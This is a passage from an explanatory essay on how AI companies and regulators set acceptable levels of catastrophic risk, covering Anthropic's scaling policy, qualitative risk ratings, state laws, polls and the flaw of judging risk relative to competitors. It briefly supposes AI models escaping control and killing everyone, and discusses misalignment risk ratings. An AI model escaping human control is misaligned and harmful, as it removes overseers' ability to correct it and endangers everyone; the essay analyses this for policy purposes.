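Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, but it has since moved further away from a fixed limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy listed the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

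In most cases, the standard recommended for the industry is "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. The policy is quite precise about other things. For example, AI progress counts as dramatically faster if one year brings as much as two years would have before. But the policy gives severities for catastrophes without probabilities. One category covers new biological or chemical weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19, which has killed at least 7 million people. At L = 1,000, the yearly probability of a disaster that killed 7 million people could be at most 1 in 7,000.

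Anthropic also publishes risk reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. This is closer to a cost-benefit test than to a death limit. Anthropic rates the risks in words. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low" in its August 2026 report, up from "very low" in February.

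*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online commentary on Anthropic's report, shows how the company splits the expected harm into several parts and writes each part as a product of factors, much as an engineer would. But Anthropic rates most of the factors only as "low", "very low" or "somewhat low", and nobody can multiply these words without first giving them numbers. If "low" means 10%, three low factors make 1 in 1,000, but if it means 1%, they make 1 in a million. For a disaster that killed everyone, the first product gives 8 million expected deaths and the second gives 8,000. Neither figure is an estimate of the actual risk, because many of the disasters Anthropic has in mind would kill far fewer people. Still, a reader can't tell from the word "low" whether a model would meet any given limit.

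Outsiders can still challenge the reasoning. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February claim that AI automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim.

Governments have let AI companies decide what probability of catastrophe to accept. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the Code requires companies to apply criteria for accepting risk and to include a safety margin, in case tests miss an ability or users get around a safeguard. But each company writes its own criteria, and it can describe risks in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. A company that accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance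 of catastrophe and one that accepted a 1 in a billion chance could both have criteria that include a safety margin.

American states have put casualty figures into law, but these figures define what counts as a catastrophe and do not limit its probability. California's SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used a figure of 100 people. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a safety policy, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy. A developer could therefore reduce its risk of these fines by promising very little in its policy.

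### Reasons for leaving the number out

The companies' main defence is that nobody can estimate these risks well. Koessler and colleagues favour risk limits but accept that this is the strongest objection to them. There is little data from past incidents, and even developers don't fully understand why their systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might want to misuse them.

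Safeguards add further uncertainty. The Next Web reports that over eleven months Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Contractors may be much less likely than the general public to want such a weapon, so the added danger could have been small. But any risk estimate based on the filters blocking, say, 99% of dangerous requests would have been wrong for all of those chats. Testing how well the filters work would not reveal that they were off.

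Collman and colleagues think uncertainty is a reason to publish numbers. They work at MIRI and believe the most likely result of building superhuman AI is disaster, so they expect honest figures to look terrible, but their argument doesn't depend on that. If a company published its estimates, critics could say which ones were wrong and why, and the company could correct them. The estimates should include the chance that the company has failed to think of a danger, detect a dangerous ability or contain it. At the time, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that this would be a good reason only if Anthropic could also show that the risk was below some stated figure.

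This is a good reason to publish estimates, but a weaker reason to make a model's approval depend on them. A binding limit rewards whoever reports the lowest number, as it would for virus laboratories. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step. For a biological attack, one would estimate how much a model helps someone think of the attack, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. No single assessor could then manipulate the total to meet the limit, though they could all still miss the same route to disaster.

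Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Nobody limits the expected deaths from electricity as a whole, and its suppliers aren't responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues answer that the law already deals with this problem, because causing harm is not by itself enough to make someone liable. A regulator could choose to limit only certain effects, particularly single events that kill many people and for which no company further down the supply chain is responsible.

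That restriction seems necessary for a death limit to work, because ordinary deaths count towards the limit too. Chatbots already give bad medical advice, and some have helped people to attempt suicide. If such cases killed 1,000 people a year worldwide, they alone would use up a limit of 1,000, even if the same systems saved far more lives in hospitals. A separate allowance for catastrophes would avoid this.

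### What polls have asked

Polls show that many people worry about extinction from AI, but not how much risk they would accept. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. In 2024, 273 Harvard undergraduates answered the same question, and about 40% agreed. In the audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, 93% agreed before the talk and 96% after it.

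People could call the problem a global priority whether they would accept a 1% chance of extinction, a one-in-a-billion chance, or none. The results therefore support spending money on the problem but don't establish a value for L. The gap between 70% and 40% is also a reason not to treat any one group's answer as the public's.

### Five companies, all within the limit

Even if society agreed on a limit, AI companies could each meet it while their combined risk exceeded it, because each might count only the risk it adds to that of its competitors. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of thirteen organisations. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already create. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it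 to relax its safeguards if another company released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Some of these policies have since changed, but the reasoning is worth examining because it is so natural.

Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help terrorists start an epidemic that would kill 10 million people. If any one model has weak safeguards, terrorists will use that one, and the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1 in 1,000, which means 10,000 expected deaths a year. If all five models have strong safeguards, the chance falls to 1 in 20,000, which means 500 expected deaths a year. With a limit of L = 1,000, society should therefore insist on strong safeguards for all five models.

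Now suppose that all five companies have weak safeguards, and each calculates how much risk it adds. If any one of them strengthened its safeguards, terrorists would switch to the other four, and the chance would still be 1 in 1,000. Each company therefore correctly finds that it adds no expected deaths, even though the five together cause 10,000 expected deaths a year.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts reject this argument and hold every owner liable.

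In practice, a company that relaxes its safeguards will probably add some risk. Terrorists may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find that model difficult to use. They may also get more help from two models with different strengths than from one. To claim that it adds no risk, a company would have to know the abilities and safeguards of its rivals' models in detail, and companies have trouble assessing even their own. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot that gives dangerous health advice gains a million users, more people will follow that advice, whatever other chatbots do.

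Risks can also build up one release at a time. Suppose each of the five companies releases a model that adds 900 expected deaths a year, and each counts the models already on sale as part of the background risk. Every release stays under a limit of 1,000, but the total reaches 4,500 after the first round and 9,000 after the second, which then becomes the background for the third. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem.

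Comparing models with each other also hides the total risk from loss of control. If five companies each have a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, each company can truthfully say that its model is no more dangerous than the others. But the combined chance is 4.9%, which amounts to nearly 400 million expected deaths. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might help each other, which would raise the combined chance.

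OpenAI tried to prevent a race to the bottom by promising to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor it was responding to, and to relax them only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The first promise still allows a company to weaken its safeguards greatly. If a rival's safeguards blocked 50% of dangerous requests, a company could go from blocking 99% to blocking 51% and still keep the promise, while letting through 49 times as many. The second promise is the one that matters, but in the epidemic example every company would keep it, because no single change affects the total.

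Anthropic's reason for giving up its earlier promise comes from the same problem. The company argues that if one developer paused to make its models safer while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example, one company acting alone does achieve nothing. But the other four could make the same argument, so it could justify all five in doing something that none of them should do. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

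One solution is for each company to make a promise that depends on what the others do. Anthropic has made some commitments to follow its recommendations for the industry whenever it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. If all five companies made such a promise and could check on each other, they could strengthen their safeguards together and bring expected deaths down to 500. But rivals are badly placed to check on each other, and Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge every developer's safety arguments.

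A regulator in that position could estimate the 10,000 expected deaths from all five models and assign them all to the companies whose safeguards were still weak. If all five companies had weak safeguards, each would be assigned 2,000 and exceed the limit. A company that strengthened its safeguards would be assigned none, even if the others did not follow, and the last company with weak safeguards would be assigned all 10,000.
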